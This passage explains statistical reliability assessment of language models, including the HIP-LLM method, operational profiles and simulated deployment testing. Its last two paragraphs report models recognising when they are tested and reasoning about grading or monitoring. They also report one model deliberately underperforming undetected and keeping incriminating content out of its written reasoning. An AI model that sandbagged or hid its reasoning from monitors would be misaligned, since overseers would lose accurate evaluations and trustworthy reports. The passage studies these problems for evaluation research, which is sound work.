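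Zhao's invented example is a model that answers customers' billing questions. The company accepts it only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice, is below 2.5% per conversation. If a test gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, the company should not accept the model, even though the estimate is below the limit. By the usual formula, if its conditions hold, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough to accept the model.

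Zhao also co-wrote *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced the HIP-LLM method. The paper defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing. When failures are common, this probability falls quickly as the number of tasks grows. If the accuracies the paper reports for GPT-4o on two reading benchmarks held for every future task, a user whose tasks were 90% of the easier kind would have a 26% chance of ten correct answers in a row, and a user whose tasks were 90% of the harder kind would have a 0.5% chance.

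HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++. It treats the domains as independent but lets results in one subdomain affect the estimate for another in the same domain. A model's success with Python therefore raises the assessor's confidence in its C++ coding, but not in its legal reasoning. The operational profile supplies the weights for combining the subdomains and then the domains. Two earlier statistical methods, one from an Anthropic report and one called HiBayES, don't model the profile explicitly.

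HIP-LLM starts from a set of plausible priors and calculates a posterior for each. If the posteriors are close together, the data have largely determined the result. This method reduces the effect of choosing an arbitrary prior, but it does not correct a wrong operational profile. Nobody has yet compared HIP-LLM's predictions with the failures that a particular group of users later experienced. Zhao acknowledges that the broader framework still needs this kind of validation.

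### What is harder than with a reactor

The logic of the reactor tests also applies to language models. An assessor still has to define a demand, draw demands from the profile, judge each response, allow for dependence between results, and limit the claim to the version tested. Each step is harder for language models, starting with defining a demand.

A reactor's designers can list the kinds of accident that should cause a trip, and physical laws limit the readings that each can produce. People can ask a language model anything, and in many ways. Zhao cites experiments in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. A profile therefore needs to record how people phrase a question as well as how often they ask it. The problem resembles that of crack sizes in pipe breaks, except that no equation gives the likely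 phrasings.

Models that act on other systems are harder still to test, because their behavior depends on files, websites and services that change constantly. A tester can't safely run an unreleased model on the real ones, since it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate tool responses for about 120,000 Codex tasks, and a third to try to tell each simulated continuation from the real one. The third model mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator worked unaided. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original task record, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The third model may share the simulator's blind spots, since both are language models.

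People also disagree about what counts as a failure, both on harmful requests like those in Broadwater's tests and on harmless ones. Zhao cites a study by Lexin Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were correct more often than earlier ones but avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human reviewers overlooked some of these errors, especially on hard questions.

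Updates are a problem because a test result applies only to the version tested. For a language model, the version includes the standing instructions, the documents it can search, the safety filters and the software that routes requests, any of which a company may change without renaming the model. GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1 after only about four weeks. If a regulator required a new test after every change, as at Sizewell B, testing would be almost continuous. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full assessments, and deciding in advance which events trigger a new assessment.

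Unlike a reactor protection program, a language model might behave well because it suspects a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it which came from tests. It correctly labeled 99% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests, and it labeled about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored in 62% to 76% of tests designed to reveal misaligned behavior, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Replaying real conversations removes most of the obvious clues. In a comment on a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant observed that tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspect a test, in real use as well as in simulation.

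The figures on whether models suspect a test while working depend on what they write in their reasoning. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. A monitor that reads the reasoning would count such a model as unaware of the test.
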